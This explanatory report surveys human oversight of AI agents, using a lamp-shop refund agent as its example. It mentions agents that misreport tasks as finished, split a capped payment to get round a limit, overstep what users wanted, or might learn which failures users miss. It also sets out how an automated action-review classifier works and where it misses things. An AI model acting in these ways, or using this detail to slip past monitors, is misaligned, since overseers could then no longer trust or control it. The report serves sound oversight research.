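- **Escalation triggers:** Pass a complaint to the clerk if the policy doesn't cover the fault, and alert her if refusals of one kind start to accumulate.

The considerations matter most when something unforeseen happens. An agent that responds to the reason for the €50 limit would not split the €90 claim, even though the owner never thought to forbid it. Human employees learn such reasons from training and from colleagues, and their manager can ask whether they have understood. Baum and colleagues think that people can't rely on this with an AI agent and so have to write more down.

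The owner doesn't have to get the agenda right at the first attempt. She writes it, lets the agent work, inspects the results, revises the agenda, and repeats. Inspection may reveal commitments she didn't know she had, as the declined meetings did for the head of the research group. To support this process, the software must be able to represent reasons that have exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. It must keep records that a person can read, so a million machine-readable justifications would not be enough. It must also let her change the agenda without retraining the model, soon enough for the change to affect the next round.

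The agenda also partly answers the question of whose reasons count. According to Baum and colleagues, the reasons that count are those that come with a person's roles. The owner has obligations to her customers because she sells to them, whatever she would privately prefer. She must also be ready to explain harm she couldn't have foreseen, although she may not be to blame for it. If the software failed to carry out a reasonable agenda, its provider must explain the failure.

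Under anticipatory oversight, people try to foresee which reasons will matter and correct what they missed. This is easier than foreseeing an agent's steps, but it doesn't make those steps foreseeable, and the first bad pattern will still occur before anyone has inspected it. The shop would also need its caps and holds for irreversible payments. Baum and colleagues present their proposal as an addition to such measures.

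The proposal also depends on agents following the reasons people give them. Baum and colleagues cite tests that found eleven kinds of failure in working agents, including reporting tasks as finished when they were not. They warn that agendas and inspection records could satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does. Their account covers only a single person supervising one or more agents, so it does not extend even to a shop where the owner, a manager and a clerk share the decisions.

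Baum and colleagues suspect that today's agents don't fully meet their demands. They conclude that organizations should postpone deploying agents for high-risk uses until the agents do. The lamp shop's refunds are presumably not high-risk, but a welfare office that took this advice would have to wait before letting an agent decide claims.

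## Can people catch an agent's mistakes by approving its actions?

Many agents ask a person for approval before they run a command or spend money. This gives the person causal power, since the action doesn't happen if she refuses. It does much less to keep her informed about the situation or attentive to it. Long before AI agents existed, researchers doubted that people who supervise machines stay informed or attentive enough.

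### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails, but that person kept up her skills by doing the routine part. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents. They write that the more a system can do, the more its operator loses her skills and her awareness of what is going on, so she is least prepared when she is most needed.

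A clerk who settles forty complaints a day soon learns which courier crushes boxes and how to recognize a lamp that its owner dropped. Once the refund agent handles the ordinary complaints, she sees only its short summaries of them. The cases it can't settle and passes to her are probably harder than most of those forty, and she has less recent practice in judging them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It can affect a clerk who has lost no skill. A related problem is complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because it has been reliable. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on both, including studies in which people using highly automated systems became less able to understand what the system was doing or to step in.

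Checking less is often sensible. If the clerk has seen the agent get 500 refunds right, she has good evidence that the next one will probably be right too. But a rare mistake may look just like the 500 correct refunds until she opens the photograph.

### How supervision could wear down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

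1. **Somebody has to supervise the agent while it works.** Developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, and people who look only at the finished output miss some errors, which may be costly or impossible to reverse.
2. **That person is usually the user, who has a goal of her own.** She wants the work done, but she is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe and foresee what it might lead to.
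3. **She can't keep up.** The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them.
4. **She therefore takes shortcuts.** Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people don't easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. She may assume that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that a fluent explanation is a correct one.
5. **Her abilities decline from disuse.** She has fewer occasions to look for evidence or work a problem out, and a newcomer may never learn to do so.
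6. **Training could make the next agent harder to supervise.** Companies commonly use people's feedback to train and evaluate their models. If tired users approve confident summaries and oversimplified plans, a company that counts those approvals as successes will reward its agents for producing more of them. An agent might even learn which failures users tend to miss.

These steps happen over different periods. A user can start taking shortcuts within an afternoon, but skills fade over months or years, and the effect on training would appear only in later models. The evidence is strongest for the shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, not something they have observed.

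The slogan may also be wrong about the cause of the harm, which could be delegation rather than supervision. Much of the cited evidence on skills concerns people who let AI do their work, whether or not they supervised it. A clerk who approved an agent's refunds in the morning and settled complaints by hand in the afternoon might lose very little skill.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to approve actions partway through a multi-step plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Adapting would be harder for these reasons, but it could still be possible.

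Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help. But a user needs attention and judgment to use an explanation, and she is short of both. A wrong explanation can also make her trust the agent more.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people stop a dangerous action when an agent asks permission for it. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

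Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Anthropic also put the same commands to "auto mode", in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. This automated check stopped 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check stopped the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
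|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped the command** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved the command** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers made up for few of the automated check's mistakes. Together, they and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the check alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only about 5% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, not 6. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

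A person might still add a lot to an automated check by reviewing only the few actions that the software was unsure about. They would have more time for each action and more reason to be suspicious than the testers, who had to spot one dangerous command in a stream of ordinary ones. The experiment did not test this arrangement.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The software's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Testers might also have learned from 50 harmless prompts to expect another,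 even if they weren't tired.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. Testers who saw the command early, when they had answered few prompts, still approved it about five times in six. If every tester had done as well, they would have stopped about 180 commands instead of 143.

### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. It published the results a week before it began making auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans, and it promotes the mode as a way to get more work done. Using an outside vendor and hiding the study's purpose from testers guard against some kinds of bias, but not against choosing commands that the software was good at recognizing.

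Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar figure from an earlier test, in which the software caught 83% of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The sample is small, but the result makes the experiment's 89% believable. We also need to know how often the software blocks ordinary actions, since a reviewer who refused everything would stop every dangerous command. In the earlier test, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work.

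A more serious reason for doubt is that the testers weren't working on their own code. A mistake wouldn't have harmed them, and a developer whose own database was at risk would presumably look harder. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The rate for developers at work could well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the software.

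Anthropic's earlier account calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is good advice only if they review the changes far more carefully than the testers did.

### What people approve in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many users do so by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%. Users refuse 3%, thirty times as many as that reviewer would, so most of their refusals would have to be for other reasons, such as a command that doesn't do what they wanted.

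The assumed rarity of dangerous prompts also helps explain why attention drifts. Someone who answered 100 prompts a day would see a dangerous one about every ten working days. If she caught them at the testers' rate, she would stop one about every 15 weeks.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely than single commands, which is plausible because users can compare a plan with what they had in mind. But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject a safe plan as a matter of taste, such as preferring a different software library. The rejection rate therefore shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

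Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied 48 people who supervised agents on the live web under four arrangements. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based arrangements, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. Plans seem to help more by preventing mistakes than by helping people catch them.

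Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Some people who answer permission prompts admit that they don't always read them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of them answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster.

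Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Saving attention for such requests is reasonable, but it works only if people look at each prompt long enough to recognize the dangerous ones, and most of Anthropic's testers apparently didn't.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Code review can miss harmful actions because an agent can delete data or read a password while producing code that looks good.

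Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is probably because people who let agents act without close review run into more problems, rather than because knowing about problems makes people careless.

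Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to catch a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had left out information the user needed (a few reports involved both). A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but whoever approves it authorizes any code the script contains. The study examined only failures, so it doesn't measure how often approval works.

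Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred with and without manual approval. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

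This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The two groups may have been doing different work, since people can choose their own mode. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flagged many auto-mode sessions because of attempts that the check then blocked, those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's rate.

### Do experienced users watch instead of approving?

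Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor it as it works and review the results. A user who stops answering approval prompts may have switched to one of these other methods.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

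The interpretation is reasonable, but turning off approval prompts probably explains part of the increase. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent at the next prompt, while someone who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People who watch an agent to keep it on course may also notice dangerous commands, but we can't tell how often from the interruption rate.

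Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by being more careful in other ways, but found none. When the agent did ask for approval, these developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others.

People seem to supervise agents less as the work gets harder. Among companies that build their own products on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked them as having human involvement when they had none.

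Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and its August experiment supports this. But watching an agent also has limits, since a person can't interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

### Clearer prompts and more frequent mistakes

People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants came from outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them.

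A group of 34 people who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorized ones and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. For a second group of 44 people, an AI model approved eight necessary actions itself and left the remaining ten actions, including all seven unauthorized ones, for the people to review. The table shows the share of each group that approved each unauthorized action.

| Unauthorized action | People who saw every action | People who saw what the model passed on |
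|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% |

Several differences from Anthropic's experiment could explain the higher success rate. People saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language that gave the amount or the recipient. More than a third of the actions were unauthorized, so people often had reason to refuse. They also didn't need technical knowledge to see what was wrong with reading someone's private messages.

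Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport, which many travelers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. People who saw every prompt blocked about 68% of the other actions.

The model sent every unauthorized action to people for review, but they still approved 46.1% of these actions, slightly more than people who saw everything. The difference may well be chance, and the short session left little time for fatigue. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a clerk who sees only the doubtful refunds will judge them better. Yan's prompts described each action without recommending an answer, so someone who saw nothing wrong with an action had no particular reason to refuse it.

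Supervising an agent can also make people cautious. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested manipulative website designs, participants supervising an agent were less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. But they also focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page, and some missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

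### Looking without finding

An overseer may check an agent's work and still miss mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic tests but broke one of the requirements. The participants' instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

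Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the failures came from not checking at all. Often the check was too general. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognize it.

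Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager would therefore have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the agent's work properly.

The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's concern, because people supervised better when they knew how to do the work themselves.

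A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task the agent had obviously failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Participants improved with feedback. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had performed, 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks or from suspecting a trap. The result still gives some support to the view that people will adapt to agents, provided they find out which of their approvals were wrong. Approval prompts don't provide this information, and a user who approves a harmful command may not discover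 the mistake for weeks.

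## How can agents be designed so that people can steer and stop them?

Approval prompts are only one way to control an agent. Designers can also choose how much it does between prompts, what it is able to do at all, and what people can undo afterwards. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels of autonomy and name each one after the role it leaves to the user. In the lamp shop, where the clerk is the user, they would look roughly like this:

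1. **Operator:** The clerk runs each case and calls on the refund agent when she wants help, such as a summary of a long email. It does nothing that she hasn't requested or approved.
2. **Collaborator:** The clerk and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work. She can edit the plan and take over any step.
3. **Consultant:** The agent plans and does the work, but asks the clerk about her preferences along the way. She can pause it and request changes, though she may not be able to take over.
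4. **Approver:** The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. **Observer:** The agent settles every complaint. The clerk can read its log, and her only control is an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They show how an agent could handle the same request at each of the five levels using the same model and tools. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every step, while a program that can only do sums has a lot of it if it runs unattended.

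Capability affects which levels are practical, though they are right that nobody has to build more autonomous agents just because models improve. It also affects the level an agent gets under their own method for measuring autonomy, which starts with no help, adds help until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns a level based on the help it needed. A refund agent that couldn't read photographs would need more help from the clerk and so get a lower level, whatever its designers intended. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead proposes inspecting the agent's code and scoring its possible impact and built-in oversight.

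Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. A buyer would learn from the certificate what role people have, but not whether they can perform it. For example, the same level-4 certificate could cover a clerk who has three minutes for each refund and one who has nine seconds.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the levels to 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people had a large role in setting up an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5. Some products covered several levels, so a user might get an answer to one request and be surprised when the next triggered a purchase.

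### Limits on what an agent can do

Narrow permissions are useful because they still work when the model misunderstands its instructions. The shop might let the refund agent open only the order named in a complaint and pay only the card the customer used. A fraudster then can't persuade it to pay another account. But a customer whose card has expired will need the clerk, and somebody has to keep the permissions up to date.

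Coding agents can work in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer permission prompts when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, but warns that giving it this freedom is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

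Actions that are harmless separately can do harm together, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. The refund agent may read a customer's address and may send email, but it shouldn't email one customer's address to another. One solution is to tighten the agent's permissions as it works. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a rule that once an agent has read data, it needs approval to send anything to a destination outside an approved list.

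They applied the rule to recordings of 2,158 test runs, some of which included attacks on the agent. In 29 runs, the attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have triggered a prompt to a person for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. It added only nine prompts to the 1,895 that the simpler rule produced in runs without an attack. But all 11 extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data, so the result may not extend to other kinds of attack.

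Spending limits cap the cost of mistakes without making them less likely. A limit of €50 per payment didn't stop the agent from paying €45 twice on a €90 claim, but a limit per customer would have. Limits can also block valid payments when customers most need them. If 300 lamps arrive cracked in one delivery, refunds of €45 each come to €13,500, above the shop's daily limit of €10,000. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests a softer limit, in which accumulating costs or unusual behavior prompt a review. The manager could then see what had happened and raise the limit for the day.

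### Plans and questions

After the bad delivery, the agent might propose to refund everyone who received a lamp from that batch without asking for photographs. If the manager has to approve the plan, she can notice that it would also pay people whose lamps arrived intact. Requiring approval can keep the agent from repeating one misunderstanding 300 times. It also delays the start of the work and offers little protection if the agent later departs from the plan, so the agent should have to get approval again when the plan changes.

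An agent can also ask a question when it lacks information. Suppose a customer's lamp flickers and the agent needs to know which dimmer she uses. It could search her old emails, ask the clerk, or continue with the rest of the case for now. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this choice for several agents that share one person's attention.

In the model, each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the information may not be there. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the emails mention the dimmer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the mention if it exists. The first search has a 25% chance of success. After one failure, the chance falls to about 17%, and after two, to 10%. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

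Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since it can keep working while the person answers, and that agents can't work out the best order for their questions separately, because each answer delays the others. In simulations, their method for coordinating questions reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. But the researchers assume that the person always answers correctly, which becomes less realistic as the questions pile up.

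### Undoing an action

Waghmare and Sufi also sort actions into five classes by how far people can undo them. People can fully reverse an action only if they have a complete record of the earlier state, can restore that state without anyone else's help, and do so before any outsider has seen or acted on the change. The clerk can probably reverse a note that the refund agent adds to an order, but not a refund that has gone out or an email that the customer has read.

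A one-day hold on payments would keep refunds reversible only if the agent also waited to tell customers that the money was coming. Honest customers would have to wait too.

Undoing an action can cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased changes that someone else had made since. For example, a shop that restored yesterday's order records could lose the notes its clerk added this morning.

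People also disagree about what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then rated 148 of them, again with AI assistance, and classed 67 as less reversible than the draft had. A shop should therefore check for itself whether it can undo an action before relying on a supplier's label.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to undo actions was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that few systems can undo outside effects such as payments. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should show whether users could recover from an action. This would help users decide which prompts to review carefully.

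### Stopping an agent

Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented way, even though they could act autonomously. Some of these four may have had a stop button that their documentation didn't mention, but a user in a hurry might not have found it.

On some business platforms, people could stop an agent only by stopping all agents or withdrawing the agent from use. A clerk who sees one odd refund will hesitate to stop the agent if that also holds up 200 valid refunds. If she can pause only that refund, a mistake does little harm, so she has more reason to act on a suspicion.

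Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. The refund agent may have promised a customer her money but not yet paid it. A good stop function would therefore list the unfinished tasks so that the clerk can complete or cancel them.

### Logs and identifiers

A log can help people find the cause of a mistake after it happens and prevent the next one, but getting them to notice the mistake in the log is difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an experimental Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Participants found the full record of its steps long and repetitive. One participant had the agent order a pizza and two side dishes, and believed the log when it listed three items in the cart, although the cart contained only two.

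The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested a screen that explains what the pending action would bring about, given everything the agent has already done. People who used it approved fewer unsafe actions than people who saw the same evidence as a log, though this difference could be due to chance. They also understood the situation better and decided faster.

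Keeping a log means storing more customer data and paying someone to read it. The shop could store less data and spend less on review by recording only what a reviewer needs, such as the part of the policy the agent applied and the photograph it relied on.

An identifier shows outsiders which agent they are dealing with. If customers' agents file claims with the shop, identifiers could reveal that one agent has filed forty claims. Only seven agents in the index had published stable identifiers that websites could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary browsers. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify their origin. Websites that recognize agents can also turn them away, which is a disadvantage for the agents' users and gives developers a reason to leave identifiers out.

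### When is it worth asking a person?

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that designers should explicitly decide what oversight to give each kind of action, such as payments and deletions, but that the oversight need not be the same for all of them. A simple calculation can help them decide. Let *p* be the chance that an action is bad, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *r* the chance that a reviewer notices and stops it, and *c* the cost of asking.

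Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a review, the bad action still goes ahead if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is bad, that a bad action costs $2,000, and that asking a reviewer costs $0.50, or about a minute of their time at $30 an hour.

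| Chance that the reviewer notices | Expected loss prevented | Cost of asking | Is it worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1.80 | $0.50 | Yes |
| 0.25 | $0.50 | $0.50 | Break-even |
| 0.136 | $0.27 | $0.50 | No |

The lowest rate, 0.136, is the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment. With a reviewer who catches problems at that rate, the shop would lose money by asking, even though asking an attentive reviewer the same question would be well worth the cost.

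*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule, in which an agent should ask if its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. This matches the rule above when *r* is 1, so it assumes that the person always catches the error. With the figures above, the agent should ask when the chance of a bad action exceeds 0.025%, or about 0.18% if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad actions. The paper also shows that costs rise if the agent consistently overestimates or underestimates its chance of being right.

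The calculation leaves out some losses, such as those caused when reviewers wrongly refuse good actions. It also depends on whose losses count. A shop that counted only its own money would have little reason to review the agent's refusals, because the customer bears most of the loss when a refusal is wrong.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a blunter rule. The agent should ask if it isn't confident enough, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost is above a set limit. This is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate *r*. But since nobody can unsend an email, the clerk would have to approve even routine thank-you replies, and she would soon pay less attention to the emails that mattered.

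### Why fewer prompts can make people more attentive

Each prompt leaves a reviewer with less attention for the others. With fewer prompts, the reviewer has more time for each and is less tired. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 computer alerts per shift overrode them more often than those who received fewer than 10. The evidence came partly from the nurses' own reports, and wards with more alerts may have differed in other ways.

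Removing harmless prompts also means that bad actions make up a larger share of what reviewers see, and people are better at finding things that appear more often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who almost never sees a bad action may similarly stop looking for one, although approving an agent's actions differs from searching an image.

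Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is bad. With the same illustrative figures, asking the reviewer about every action costs $500 and prevents an expected loss of only $272 at the lowest catch rate. If a filter picks out 50 actions that include the bad one, asking about those costs $25 and still prevents $272. If the catch rate also rises to 50%, the expected loss prevented rises to $1,000. The catch rate may not rise, since people in Yan's experiment did no better when a model passed on only some of the actions, but filtering would still be worthwhile. For this to hold, the filter must rarely discard a bad action, because nobody would review it.

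### When software reviews the actions

Claude Code's auto mode goes further by having software decide most cases without asking anyone. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default mode on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

Anthropic's design lets low-risk actions run without review, such as reading files, which changes nothing, and editing files within the project, which the user can check and undo later. A separate AI model, the classifier, checks all other actions before they run. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, it considers it again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, far more than the two stages together, but it missed 6.6% of overreaching actions, compared with 17% for the two stages.

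The classifier receives what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This means neither the agent nor an attacker who hides instructions on a web page can persuade it to approve something. The refund agent's checker could work the same way, receiving the owner's instructions and the proposed payment but not the customer's email. It would be hard to trick, but it couldn't check whether the lamp was really cracked.

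When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the session. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending private code to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

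The classifier is itself an AI supervising another AI, and Anthropic built both on its own models, so they may misunderstand the same things. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The agent may well have made the same mistake when it chose the action.

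The objection is less serious than it sounds if the realistic alternative is a person who approves almost everything. The classifier has a narrower task than the agent and sees different information, so some of their mistakes should differ. Outsiders can also test it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with simulated bad actions, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But Yan cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

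Automated review is also better at stopping an agent than steering it. A checker can block a payment to a strange account even if it has no information about the owner's preferences, such as her wish to be generous to a customer on day 33. She also needs some way to review the checker, such as reading a random sample of the actions it allowed, because otherwise she can't see whether it makes better decisions than she did.

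### Helping overseers do the job

Mitchell and colleagues list ways for developers and employers to support the people who supervise agents. They do not test these methods, but others have tested some of them, mostly in settings other than supervising agents.

Deliberate friction makes people think before they can continue. For instance, the clerk might have to judge a photograph before she sees what the refund agent proposes, or state an assumption her approval depends on. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which measures like these reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. However, three versions failed when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients might become violent.

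In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ahana Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to slow people down when they review AI-written plans. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants answered questions about a plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

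Participants who considered only the assumptions were the least likely to accept flawed work, but the difference was statistically significant only when they were compared with the "what if" group, not with people who answered no questions. Considering both the assumptions and the "what if" questions had no clear benefit. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that chose its prompts based on what users liked could pick the wrong ones.

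Making the agent's conclusions easier to check may work better. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Seeing the photograph next to the relevant line of the returns policy would probably help the clerk more than reading a paragraph explaining the agent's conclusion that the lamp is cracked.

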